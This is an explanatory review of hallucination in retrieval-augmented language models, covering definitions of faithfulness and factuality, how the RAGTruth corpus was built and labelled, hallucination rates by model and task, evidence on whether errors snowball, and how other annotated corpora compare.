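# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented language models: annotated corpora and the snowballing of errors across turns

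## What counts as a hallucination, and how a model with retrieval writes an answer

In research on language models, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the documents in the model's input do not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. As models grew more capable, the word came to cover confident falsehoods in general.

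Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard attempt to base a model's answers on better evidence. Software fetches documents for a question, adds them to the model's input and asks the model to answer from them. RAG is used because what a model has learned is fixed after training, and Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that no amount of training covers a client's files or yesterday's news.

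### From question to answer

The builders of a RAG system first split their documents into chunks and index them. When a question arrives, some systems rewrite it, because questions are rarely worded like the documents that answer them. A search program then scores the chunks against the question, either by matching words or by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), and returns the best few. Some systems then reorder or trim these. The resulting texts, called source passages, go into the prompt with the question. The model itself is usually unchanged. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so the passages may arrive in several batches.

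The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give the usual formula for the probability of the next token:

p(y | s) = exp(f(s, y)) / Σ exp(f(s, y′))

Here s is all the text so far (the instructions, the source passages, the question and the answer up to that point), y is a candidate token, f(s, y) is the score that the model assigns to y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to s, and runs the model again. The formula has no term that marks whether the model copied a date in s from a passage or made it up two sentences earlier.

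A detail in earlier text can make a model more likely to give a wrong answer associated with it, even when the text negates that detail. Sun and colleagues prompted OLMo-7B, a small open model, with a sentence about a successful singer born in New York. When they added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, the model became more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York. Sun and colleagues suggest that false premises and repeated wrong answers also strengthen the association with a wrong continuation, though they offer this only as an intuition.

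A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, and the history is all the earlier turns. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, developers by default send the full conversation, including the model's replies, with every request, though a beta feature lets Anthropic store the conversation instead. A wrong date in the first reply therefore becomes part of the input for the second. Developers can also write the earlier replies themselves, so experimenters can insert a mistake the model never made, called a planted error, and observe what follows.

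### Faithful and factual

A statement is faithful if the source passages support it and factual if it is true in the world, so it can be either one without the other.

Suppose that a town's website has a misprint. The Harrow Bridge opened in 1923, but the only passage that the search returns reads: "The Harrow Bridge, a steel arch over the river Wend, opened in 1932." The passage is right about the arch and the river. A user asks for a short description of the bridge, and the answer might contain any of these:

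| Statement in the answer | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is a steel arch. | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1932. | Yes | No |
| It opened in 1923. | No | Yes |
| It opened in 1941. | No | No |

In the third row, the model has corrected a misprint, perhaps using its training data, but an annotator who checks only against the passage will mark the correction as a hallucination. The label would be "conflict", which means that the statement contradicts the source passages. If the model had added that trams cross the bridge, the label would be "baseless information", which means that the passages neither state nor support it. That label would apply even if trams do cross the bridge.

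Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the two criteria formally. Write R for the reference text and c for a claim, which is a single checkable statement extracted from an answer. Then:

- an answer fails on faithfulness if it contains some c that R does not support;
- an answer fails on factual correctness if it contains some c that R contradicts, or some c that is specific and false.

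The criteria give different results for true additions, such as the trams. The second criterion also assumes that R is correct. That assumption is reasonable for the answer keys that Valjakka and colleagues use, but it would give the wrong result for the misprinted bridge.

A count of hallucinations means little unless the reader knows which criterion the labeller used, because the choice of criterion can change the count greatly. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and then asked several language models to label the same answers. With a prompt that described faithfulness, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers from one small model that the human annotator had accepted. With a prompt that described factual correctness, it flagged 40. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 with the first prompt and 24 with the second, so the size of the effect depends on how a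 given judge interprets a loosely worded prompt.

Liu and colleagues propose that every benchmark specify which world serves as the reference, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes priority when sources disagree. In their example, a model has a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct. In RAG, documents usually override the model's memory. If memory overrode the documents instead, the 1923 answer about the bridge would no longer be a hallucination.

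*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of RAG answers with hallucinations marked by hand, gives a practical reason for counting unsupported statements as hallucinations even when they are true. Models often get detailed facts wrong when they write from memory, partly because the memory is out of date, so RAG applications usually instruct them not to state facts without support. If an answer says that a restaurant takes credit cards and the passages contain nothing about it, the statement may be true, but the reader can't tell it from a guess. Faithfulness is also much easier to check than truth, because the annotator needs only the passages and the answer.

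Open-ended benchmarks come with no passages, so their designers usually judge answers by whether they are true in the real world. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that this mixes hallucination with factual error. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the input or with the training data. On their account, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is out of date rather than hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. But if a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model answers "Paris" when asked where the document puts them, the answer is a hallucination even though the Games were in Paris. The distinction is fair, but outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so the half of the definition that depends on it is hard to apply.

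There is also an objection to the faithfulness test. In *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping to the given context is closely tied to following instructions. A model that adds a true fact from memory may not be especially prone to inventing things; it may just be bad at obeying "use only these passages". This objection is strong for baseless information that happens to be true, but much weaker for a model that reads 1932 in the passage and writes 1941, since disobedience is a poor explanation for that error. An unsupported sentence is also a problem for anyone who has to rely on the answer, whichever weakness produced it.

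### When the search is at fault

A RAG system can also fail because the search returned the wrong passages, which is a separate fault from hallucination. If no retrieved passage mentions the opening date and the model replies that it cannot find one, only the search has failed. If the model supplies a date anyway, it has also hallucinated. Tang and colleagues warn that a score based only on the final answer does not distinguish evidence the system never retrieved from evidence it retrieved and ignored.

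In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate the two by looking only at the question and the passages. The context is sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about Ali's country, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the passage also says that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer need not be correct, so the misprinted bridge passage counts as sufficient for a question about the date. When they sorted the output of leading models of 2024, they found wrong answers on a non-trivial share of questions even with sufficient context, and better search alone would not have removed these errors. Models with insufficient context were still right 35–62% of the time, so a reader who looks only at accuracy would miss those search failures.

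### Units and scores

Annotators and detection programs can judge answers at several levels of detail. At the response level, they decide whether an answer contains any hallucination. At the span level, they mark which stretches of words, or spans, are hallucinated. They can also judge individual claims. In "The steel bridge, which opened in 1941, crosses the Wend", the false claim is that the bridge opened in 1941, while an annotator might mark only "1941" as the span.

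To score a detector, researchers compare its marks with the human ones. Let TP be the number of hallucinated items that it flags correctly, FP the number of sound items that it flags by mistake, and FN the number of hallucinated items that it misses. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. If 40 of 100 answers are hallucinated and a detector flags 50, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is about 67%. A detector that flags all 100 answers has a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 57%, even though it doesn't distinguish hallucinated answers from the rest. An F1 score should therefore be reported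 with the share of answers that are hallucinated.

At span level, Niu and colleagues score detectors by character instead of by answer, which is a harsh test. If the annotator marks "1941" and the detector marks "opened in 1941", the detector has found the error, but only 4 of the 14 characters it marked are right. Its precision is therefore 29% and its F1 is 44%.

Studies of models rather than detectors often report the share of checkable claims that are hallucinated. For factual errors, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, instead report the share of claims that their checks support, which they call factual precision. This measures the model's answer and is unrelated to the precision of a detector.

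### Why errors pile up

When a long answer or conversation contains several false statements, most of them late, the first error may have led to the rest. Two other causes would produce much the same pattern.

The causal explanation, called snowballing, is that an earlier false statement makes later ones more likely. This is plausible because a model generates each token based on the text before it, including any errors.

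Errors may instead share a cause. Some topics are hard for a given model, so it makes errors on them both early and late in an answer. Suppose a model gets 2% of claims wrong on easy topics and 30% wrong on hard ones, half of all topics are hard, and no claim influences another. Across all answers, a claim that follows a false claim is then wrong 28% of the time, compared with 14% for a claim that follows a true one. The rate doubles without any snowballing because an early error is a sign that the topic is hard.

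A longer answer is also more likely to contain an error, even if the error rate per claim stays the same. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 40 claims has an 87% chance. The rate per claim may also rise as a text goes on. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways this could happen without any error causing another: a longer text may be harder for the model to handle, or the model may use up the facts it has learned reliably and turn to ones it has learned less reliably.

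Researchers can settle which explanation holds by replacing one earlier statement with a false version, keeping the question, topic and length fixed, and comparing what the model writes next. Counting errors by position is not enough to tell the explanations apart.

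## RAGTruth, its construction and its findings

Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth to collect errors that models make in ordinary use. Most earlier datasets contained hallucinations that researchers had synthesised or provoked, for instance with prompts that clash with common knowledge, and such errors can differ a lot from natural ones. The existing collections of natural errors were small and did not focus on RAG. A large collection is expensive to build because most of what a model writes from its sources is sound, so people have to read a great deal of text to find enough mistakes.

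The corpus contains 17,790 answers, and annotators marked 14,289 hallucinated spans in 7,664 of them. All the answers came from 2023 models, so the rates below shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems. They still show how much a hallucination rate depends on the task, the labelling rules and the unit of counting.

### The inputs and the models

Niu and colleagues assembled 2,965 inputs for three tasks:

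- For 989 inputs, the model answers a question. The questions come from MS MARCO, a dataset of search questions with passages from the web. Niu and colleagues kept only questions about daily life, which are easier to annotate, and gave the model three passages for each.
- For 1,033 inputs, the model describes a restaurant or nightlife business from a listing in the Yelp Open Dataset. The listing has fields for such things as parking, reservations, outdoor seating, WiFi and takeaway, plus up to three customer reviews. It is in JSON, a text format that pairs the name of each field with a value.
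- For 943 inputs, the model summarises a news article. Of these articles, 628 come from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard dataset for summarisation, and 315 are recent articles from an unnamed news platform.

Only the question-answering task uses retrieved passages in the usual sense. In the other two tasks, the model is given the document it has to write from. RAGTruth therefore measures how models use the sources they are given, and provides little evidence about retrieval. Each answer is a single reply to a single prompt, so the corpus might contain evidence of snowballing within an answer but cannot contain any of snowballing across turns.

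The prompts varied in strictness. The question-answering prompt required the model to use only the three passages, and to reply that it was unable to answer if they lacked the information. The prompt for business descriptions included "Don't make up information," while the news prompt called only for a summary within a word limit. These differences bear on Fan and colleagues' objection that an unsupported true statement may show disobedience more than a tendency to invent. A model that added a true fact to an answer was breaking an explicit instruction, while one that added a true fact to a news summary was not, but the annotators were to mark both.

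Niu and colleagues collected responses to every input from six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. They ran a compressed version of the largest Llama 2 model, with its parameters stored at lower precision, which may have reduced its accuracy. They also adjusted the prompts slightly to suit each model.

The corpus has one answer per model and input. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that the models' settings left some randomness in the choice of words, so a model that hallucinated about a restaurant might have written a description without hallucinations on most other tries. This is a limitation for studies of single answers, but it matters less for averages over a thousand inputs.

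### What the annotators did

The annotators came from a professional vendor and earned $25 an hour. All were proficient in English and had a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a related field. Each annotator saw the source and all six answers on one screen, marked every span that contained a hallucination, and gave it one of four labels. Two people annotated each answer independently, for a total of more than 35,000 readings. A third review followed when their annotations differed considerably.

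Putting six answers on one screen saves time because the annotator reads the source only once. It may also make a claim that appears in only one answer easier to notice than a mistake that most of the models made.

The labels divide conflict and baseless information into an evident and a subtle form each. The examples here are from Niu and colleagues, in paraphrase:

| Label | Meaning | In the source | In the answer |
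|---|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Directly contradicts the source and is easy to check, such as a wrong number or name | Most of about 500 injured people reached Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu |
| Subtle conflict | Departs from the source in a way that alters its meaning, often through a word with different implications | A reviewer struggled to find a table because the restaurant is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
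| Evident baseless information | Adds invented or hypothetical details that the source does not support | A couple divorced in 1968 | The couple divorced in 1968 but later reconciled |
| Subtle baseless information | Goes beyond the source with inferred details, opinions or common assumptions | A recipe calls for onions | The recipe calls for cooked onions |

Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. The evident form made up a large share of both.

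The paper's main worked example starts from the question "how to prepare to get an ultrasound?" According to the first passage, 3D ultrasounds are best done between 20 and 32 weeks to get good pictures, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. One model advised the user to book a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotator first identifies the claim that weeks 20 to 32 give the best pictures. This contradicts the passage, so the label is conflict. The conflict is evident because anyone can compare the two ranges. The annotator marked all eleven words of the quoted phrase.

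It is a good example partly because it isn't clear-cut. Both numbers in the answer are in the passage, and the model's only error was attaching them to the wrong adjective; "good pictures" would have needed no annotation. A second annotator might reasonably have marked only "best", or only "20 and 32". A lenient one might have let the sentence pass because the passage recommends weeks 20 to 32.

The line between evident and subtle is shakier still. One reviewer praised a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and a model wrote that the happy hour runs every day from 4 to 7 pm. Niu and colleagues give this as an example of subtle baseless information. Another model read that a restaurant offers takeaway and added that it delivers, which they give as an example of the evident kind. By their own definitions I would expect the reverse, 

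since exact hours are an invented detail, while delivery is a common assumption about a place that does takeaway. Niu and colleagues report no agreement figures for the separate labels, so counts that depend on the difference between evident and subtle deserve some caution.

### True additions and empty fields

Two of the labelling rules are open to dispute, and Niu and colleagues tagged the affected spans so that other researchers could apply different rules.

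RAGTruth's annotators marked statements that the source does not support as hallucinations even if they may be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the news article never names. They gave these statements the tag "implicit_true". The trams on the Harrow Bridge would get this tag. The tag covers 1,928 spans, or 13.5% of the total, but the share varies by task: about 29% of the spans in answers to questions, 10% in business descriptions and 8% in summaries. That pattern makes sense, because models have learned much more about everyday questions than about a particular bar in Santa Barbara. The tag means only that a statement may be true, so removing the tagged spans does not leave a clean list of factual errors.

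Later annotators have kept much the same rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts sentences labelled "Not Mentioned" as unfaithful, but those labelled "Supplementary" as faithful.

The other rule concerns empty fields, which JSON marks as "null". Niu and colleagues noticed that some models often read null as "no", for example by writing that a restaurant has no outdoor seating when the listing has null for that field. Since the Yelp listings normally express a negative with "False" or "No", they decided that null must mean "unknown". Annotators therefore marked such statements as evident baseless information and added the tag "due_to_null". The tag covers 1,642 spans, all in business descriptions, where it accounts for 17.7% of the annotated spans.

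The rule is defensible from the customer's side, because a person who reads that there is no outdoor seating may go elsewhere when the field was only blank. It is less fair to the models, because the prompt for writing the descriptions did not explain null, whereas Niu and colleagues did explain it in the prompt they later gave to models acting as detectors. The rule also affected the models very unevenly. It accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 spans in business descriptions, but only 69 of GPT-3.5's 384.

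### How far the annotators agreed

The two annotators agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination for 91.8% of answers, and their span-level agreement was 78.8%. Niu and colleagues do not give a formula for the span figure, so it is unclear how much two spans had to overlap to count as a match.

Raw agreement makes labels look more reliable than they are, because two people will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction:

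κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose each annotator flags 43% of answers, the share flagged in the final labels. If they chose those answers at random, they would both flag about 18% of answers (0.43 × 0.43) and both pass about 32% (0.57 × 0.57), so they would agree on about 51%. With an observed agreement of 91.8%, kappa is then (0.918 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.83.

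This is only an illustration, since Niu and colleagues do not report how often each annotator flagged an answer. A kappa of 0.83 would still be good, but correcting for chance agreement lowers the score more where hallucinations are rare. Only about 14% of the answers from the two OpenAI models contain a marked span, and at that rate annotators would agree about 76% of the time by chance. If they agreed on 91.8% of these answers too, kappa would be only about 0.65.

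Agreement also can't reveal errors that both annotators missed, since missing the same invented detail counts as agreeing. Such misses seem to have been common. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, re-annotated the test portion of the corpus and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels contain.

### Rates by task and model

Under the original labels, 43.1% of all responses contain at least one hallucination. The rate is 68.6% for business descriptions, 29.1% for answers to questions, 30.9% for summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles and 27.6% for summaries of recent news. Without the business descriptions, the rate drops to about 29%.

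The models differ even more than the tasks. These percentages follow from the published counts:

| Model | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All answers | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% | 533 |
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% | 485 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% | 3,302 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% | 3,799 |
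| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% | 2,608 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% | 3,562 |

The overall rate of 43.1% combines two models that average about 14% with four that average about 58%, over a mix of tasks that Niu and colleagues chose for variety. Only the largest Llama in the table has a rate near 43.1%. Different models or tasks would have produced a different figure, so it does not represent the rate at which RAG systems in general hallucinate, even for 2023.

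Niu and colleagues attribute many of the errors in business descriptions to poor handling of JSON, especially of opening times and attributes. Dubanowska and colleagues reproduce a typical case, in which an Indian restaurant's listing has "no" in the WiFi field but Llama 2 7B mentions free WiFi. These descriptions also state many small facts in about 150 words, and a model can get any of them wrong.

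The gap between tasks can make pooled detector scores misleading. Dubanowska and colleagues found that, on answers from Llama 2 7B, a rule that flags every business description and nothing else scored about as well as several published detectors. Niu and colleagues avoided this problem by also reporting detector results for each task.

The hallucination rate was slightly lower for recent news than for the older CNN/Daily Mail articles. This is somewhat surprising, because a model may have seen the older articles in training. But the recent articles were also shorter, averaging 369 words against 648, and their summaries averaged 89 words against 124, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

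### Density, and which GPT model did better

An answer with one wrong word and an answer with six invented details both count once in the table of rates. To compare models more finely, Niu and colleagues use hallucination density, which is the number of spans per 100 words:

density = 100 × number of hallucinated spans / number of words

Among the Llama models, hallucination density falls with model size on questions and summaries. From the smallest model to the largest, it is 0.59, 0.48 and 0.40 on questions, and 0.58, 0.41 and 0.26 on summaries. On business descriptions, the middle model has the highest density (1.27, 1.53 and 1.15). Density has its own limitation, because it counts a twenty-word span the same as a one-word span.

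Niu and colleagues describe GPT-4 as having the lowest hallucination frequency of the six models. This is correct by number of hallucinated spans, with 485 for GPT-4 and 533 for GPT-3.5. However, GPT-4 has slightly more answers with at least one such span, 406 against 401. A difference of five answers in 2,965 is negligible, but the differences by task are larger and run in opposite directions. GPT-4 hallucinated in fewer answers to questions (48 against 75) but in more business descriptions (290 against 272) and summaries (74 against 54).

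The rule on empty fields in Yelp listings has a large effect on this comparison. Without the "due_to_null" spans, GPT-4's total would fall to 276 and GPT-3.5's to 464. In the published figures for business descriptions, GPT-4 has fewer spans than GPT-3.5 but a higher density (0.27 against 0.18), because its descriptions were much shorter (the figures imply roughly 130 words against 210). Without the null spans, GPT-4 would have the lower density, at about 0.11 against 0.15.

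The published totals aren't enough to determine how many answers would become clean under the looser rule, because an answer with a null span may also have other marked spans. Anyone with the corpus can count these answers.

### Longer answers

To study length, Niu and colleagues removed the longest and shortest 5% of cases in each task, sorted the rest into three groups of equal size, and counted the spans per answer in each group. They conclude that the number of hallucinations generally grows with the length of the answer. It does, but a longer answer has more room for errors, as the first section explained. A rough rate per 100 words is more informative. The last column below uses the midpoint of each group's length range, because the average lengths are not published:

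| Task | Length of answer (words) | Spans per answer | Spans per 100 words (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 19–93 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Questions | 93–138 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Questions | 138–257 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Business descriptions | 93–131 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Business descriptions | 131–175 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Business descriptions | 175–258 | 1.69 | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 44–87 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Summaries | 87–119 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
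| Summaries | 119–245 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Measured this way, the rate per word does not rise with length for business descriptions or summaries, and if anything it falls. For questions, the longest answers seem somewhat worse. If false statements were causing many more false statements, one would expect longer answers to have higher rates in all three tasks. However, the midpoints are too crude to rule out a modest effect.

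The rise for questions may also reflect which models wrote the longest answers. The published densities imply that the Llama models wrote about 135 to 175 words per answer, while the OpenAI models wrote about 75 to 85. The longest third must therefore include a great many answers from Llama models, which hallucinated far more often at any length. Separating the effect of length from that of the model would require comparing long and short answers from the same model.

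Source length had little effect on hallucination in two of the three tasks. From the shortest group of sources to the longest, answers to questions averaged 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 hallucinated spans, and business descriptions averaged 1.51, 1.48 and 1.49. Only summaries got worse, rising from 0.29 to 0.36 to 0.44. Niu and colleagues suggest that the sources for the other two tasks are more structured, so extra length makes them little harder to understand. That may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that the news prompt set the word limit at a quarter of the article's length, up to 200 words, so longer articles also called for longer summaries.

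### Errors near the end

Niu and colleagues also plotted where the marked spans fall in the answers, after scaling every answer to the same length. In answers to questions and in news summaries, hallucinations are significantly more likely towards the end. Business descriptions instead have relatively more hallucinations in the first half, many of them about attributes such as WiFi or reservations.

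Snowballing would produce a cluster of late errors, since the end of an answer has the most text before it that could contain an error, but the order of the content could produce the same pattern. The business descriptions show how strongly the position of errors can depend on content. If the hard material comes early, so do the errors. Answers to questions may have the opposite layout, because a model might use what the passages offer in its first few sentences and then fill out the ending with general advice that no passage supports. The last sentence would then be the most likely to contain a hallucination even if everything before it were correct. A plot that pools thousands of answers can't distinguish this from a chain of errors, because it doesn't show whether the answers with late errors also had early ones. Even if they did, a hard topic could account for both.

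In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) investigated the causes of late errors in long summaries. They split each summary into five equal parts and used a program to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported the facts in each part. For sources of about 7,000 tokens, the score of a small Llama 3.1 model fell from 0.73 in the first part to 0.62 in the last. Summaries from Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini also got worse towards the end. A Mistral model's score rose from 0.82 to 0.85 at this length and showed no consistent decline at other lengths. All four models write one token after another, so late errors are common but not an inevitable result of writing this way.

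One possible cause is that summaries put the main points first and leave less important material, which may be harder to get right, for the end. Yang and colleagues tested this with summaries written by people. Scores for these summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered, while those for the Llama model's summaries of articles from the same dataset ended below 0.6. The usual structure of a summary is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

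They also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In most of the models, though not in Mistral, attention shifted from the source to the text already written as the summary grew longer. These results fit the pattern of errors, but they are a correlation across four models. The shift also differs from snowballing, which requires an earlier statement to be false. A model that attends less to its source late in a summary will make more mistakes there even if its earlier sentences are all true.

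### Runs of marked words

Another statistic from RAGTruth's labels appears to be strong evidence of snowballing. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) converted the labelled spans into a label for every word and found that 5.6% of words are hallucinated. The probability that a word is hallucinated is 0.902 if the previous word was hallucinated and 0.006 if it was not, a ratio of about 150. Itkin attributes these runs of hallucinated words to the model taking its own errors as input, which biases it towards continuing the false account.

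Most of that contrast arises because annotators mark whole phrases. The eleven-word span about ultrasounds contains a single mistake, but ten of its words follow another marked word. Across the corpus, the answers contain about 2.3 million words, of which 5.6%, or about 130,000, are marked. These are divided among 14,289 spans, an average of about nine words per span. Eight of every nine marked words would then follow another marked word, a probability of 0.89. The probability that a new span starts after an unmarked word would be about 0.0065. Both numbers are close to Itkin's, even though the calculation assumes that spans do not influence one another.

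In a narrower sense, the start of a false phrase does lead to the rest of it. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, reran the four open models on RAGTruth's answers to recover the probabilities they assign to each token. The models were noticeably uncertain at the first token of a hallucinated span, but at later tokens their uncertainty was hardly different from that in sound text. In the invented happy hour, for example, many hours are possible when the model begins to give a time, but after "daily from 4 pm to", an hour in the early evening is a natural continuation. That continuation completes a single false detail. Snowballing would require the false happy hour to make a separate statement, such as one about the restaurant's prices or parking, more likely to be false.

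## Other corpora, and how reliable the labels are

RAGTruth's hallucination rate of 43% depends on its use of naturally occurring errors, human span labels and a strict rule on unsupported statements. Other corpora were built differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable with RAGTruth's.

### The corpora

Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, wanted questions whose answers the models could not have learned in training. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles newer than 22 February 2024, checked that the cited references were just as recent, and had GPT-4o write a question about each sentence. They put each question into two prompts, one with the passage that answers it and one with an unrelated passage. Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, both released in 2023, generated the answers. An unsupported statement is therefore very unlikely to have come from the training data,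 and a correct answer given without the passage is very likely a guess.

*RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) contains 100,000 examples from 12 existing datasets on medicine, law, finance, customer support and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku generated most of the answers, and GPT-4 judged every sentence. One of the 12 datasets, *DelucionQA* (Sadat, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), also has human labels for its original answers. Its questions are about the manual of a Jeep, where a wrong answer could damage the car or endanger the people in it.

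FaithBench, which Bao, Li and colleagues published in 2025, contains human-labelled summaries by several models. Mu-SHROOM, organised in 2025 by Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, is a multilingual competition in which teams test their detectors on the same data. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues presented the TRIVIA+ corpus at the ACL conference in July 2026, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. It has 3,224 answers and unusually long sources, which average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's questions.

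The table adds RAGTruth and HaluEval, a 2023 corpus of deliberately false answers, for comparison.

| Corpus | Errors | Labels from | Unit | True statement without support in the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Natural | People | Spans | Hallucination, with a tag |
| HalluRAG | Natural | GPT-4o | Sentences | Hallucination |
| RAGBench | Natural | GPT-4 | Sentences | Can pass as a well-known fact |
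| DelucionQA | Natural | People | Sentences | Hallucination |
| FaithBench | Natural | People | Spans | Separate "benign" label |
| Mu-SHROOM | Natural | People | Spans | Not a hallucination, because annotators check facts and the model has no passages |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | People | Sentences | Hallucination if it concerns a particular person, date or event |
| HaluEval | Inserted | The request for a false answer | Answers | Not applicable |

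### What the design does to the rate

**Natural or inserted errors.** Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated because its builders asked GPT-3.5 for that many false ones, so the rate doesn't measure how often models err. Inserted errors are also too easy to detect. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to detect hallucinations, and it scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+.

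Researchers can also raise the rate of natural errors by choosing the inputs. In HalluRAG, half of the prompts lack the answer by design. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues first put the questions to the largest of their three models and kept those where its answer shared almost no words with the reference answer. They expected such answers to contain more hallucinations, which would save annotators' time. The resulting hallucination rate of 35% is useful for testing detectors, but it isn't an estimate of how often those models hallucinate on ordinary questions.

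HalluRAG's labels are based on GPT-4o's answers to four yes-or-no questions about each sentence: whether it conflicts with the passage, whether the passage supports it, whether it contains factual information, and whether it fails to give a clear answer. A fixed table turned each combination of answers into a label. Ridder and Schilling compared the results with human labels for 274 sentences and found six mismatches, all of which they considered debatable.

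That is a good result, but the fixed table contains an odd rule. It counts "I don't know" as a hallucination when the passage contains the answer, and as sound when the passage is unrelated. A model that says "I don't know" unnecessarily fails to use the passage but doesn't invent a fact, so HalluRAG's hallucination rate mixes two different kinds of error.

The check on RAGBench's labels is weaker. Friel and colleagues report 93% agreement between GPT-4 and the human labels in DelucionQA, but only after removing every answer with a sentence that the human annotators had labelled "Neither" rather than "Supported" or "Conflicted". With those answers included, agreement was 76%. Friel and colleagues removed them because many of the "Neither" sentences were filler, such as "Here are the steps:", or correct statements that the manual did not mention something. But baseless information, the most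 common kind of hallucination in RAGTruth, also belongs under "Neither". The 93% figure therefore mainly measures how well GPT-4 distinguishes support from contradiction, which is the easier part of the task.

RAGBench's rates also look odd. About 16% of answers are hallucinated in a dataset on COVID-19 research and 13% in one of web searches, but only about 1% in each of three datasets that require reading contracts of some 11,000 tokens or doing arithmetic with financial tables. Friel and colleagues describe the contracts as especially challenging. The models may have done very well on these three datasets, but GPT-4 may also have missed errors in the material that was hardest to check. Its instructions allowed it to accept a calculation as "numerical reasoning" without citing a sentence that supports the result. The comparison with human labels used a car manual, so it doesn't show how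 accurate GPT-4's labels are for contracts or financial tables.

A rate per sentence is usually lower than a rate per answer for the same text, because a single hallucinated sentence makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 21% of its sentences in HalluRAG and in 52% of its answers to RAGTruth's questions. It wrote about two sentences per prompt in HalluRAG, so if the hallucinated sentences were spread at random, about 38% of its answers would contain one. On that assumption, the difference in unit accounts for about half of the gap. Mistral-7B hallucinated in about 10% of its sentences in HalluRAG and 38% of its answers in RAGTruth. The unit explains almost none of that gap, because Mistral-7B usually wrote a single sentence in HalluRAG. A likelier reason is that HalluRAG's answers are shorter. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) found that RAGTruth's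 answers to questions are on average about four times as long.

Labeling whole sentences also overstates how much of a text is wrong. RAGBench treats a partly supported sentence as hallucinated, so one wrong word is enough to mark the whole sentence. To score a detector word by word on HalluRAG, Furumai and colleagues had to mark every word of each hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. To their knowledge, RAGTruth is the only public RAG corpus with human labels fine enough for word-by-word scoring.

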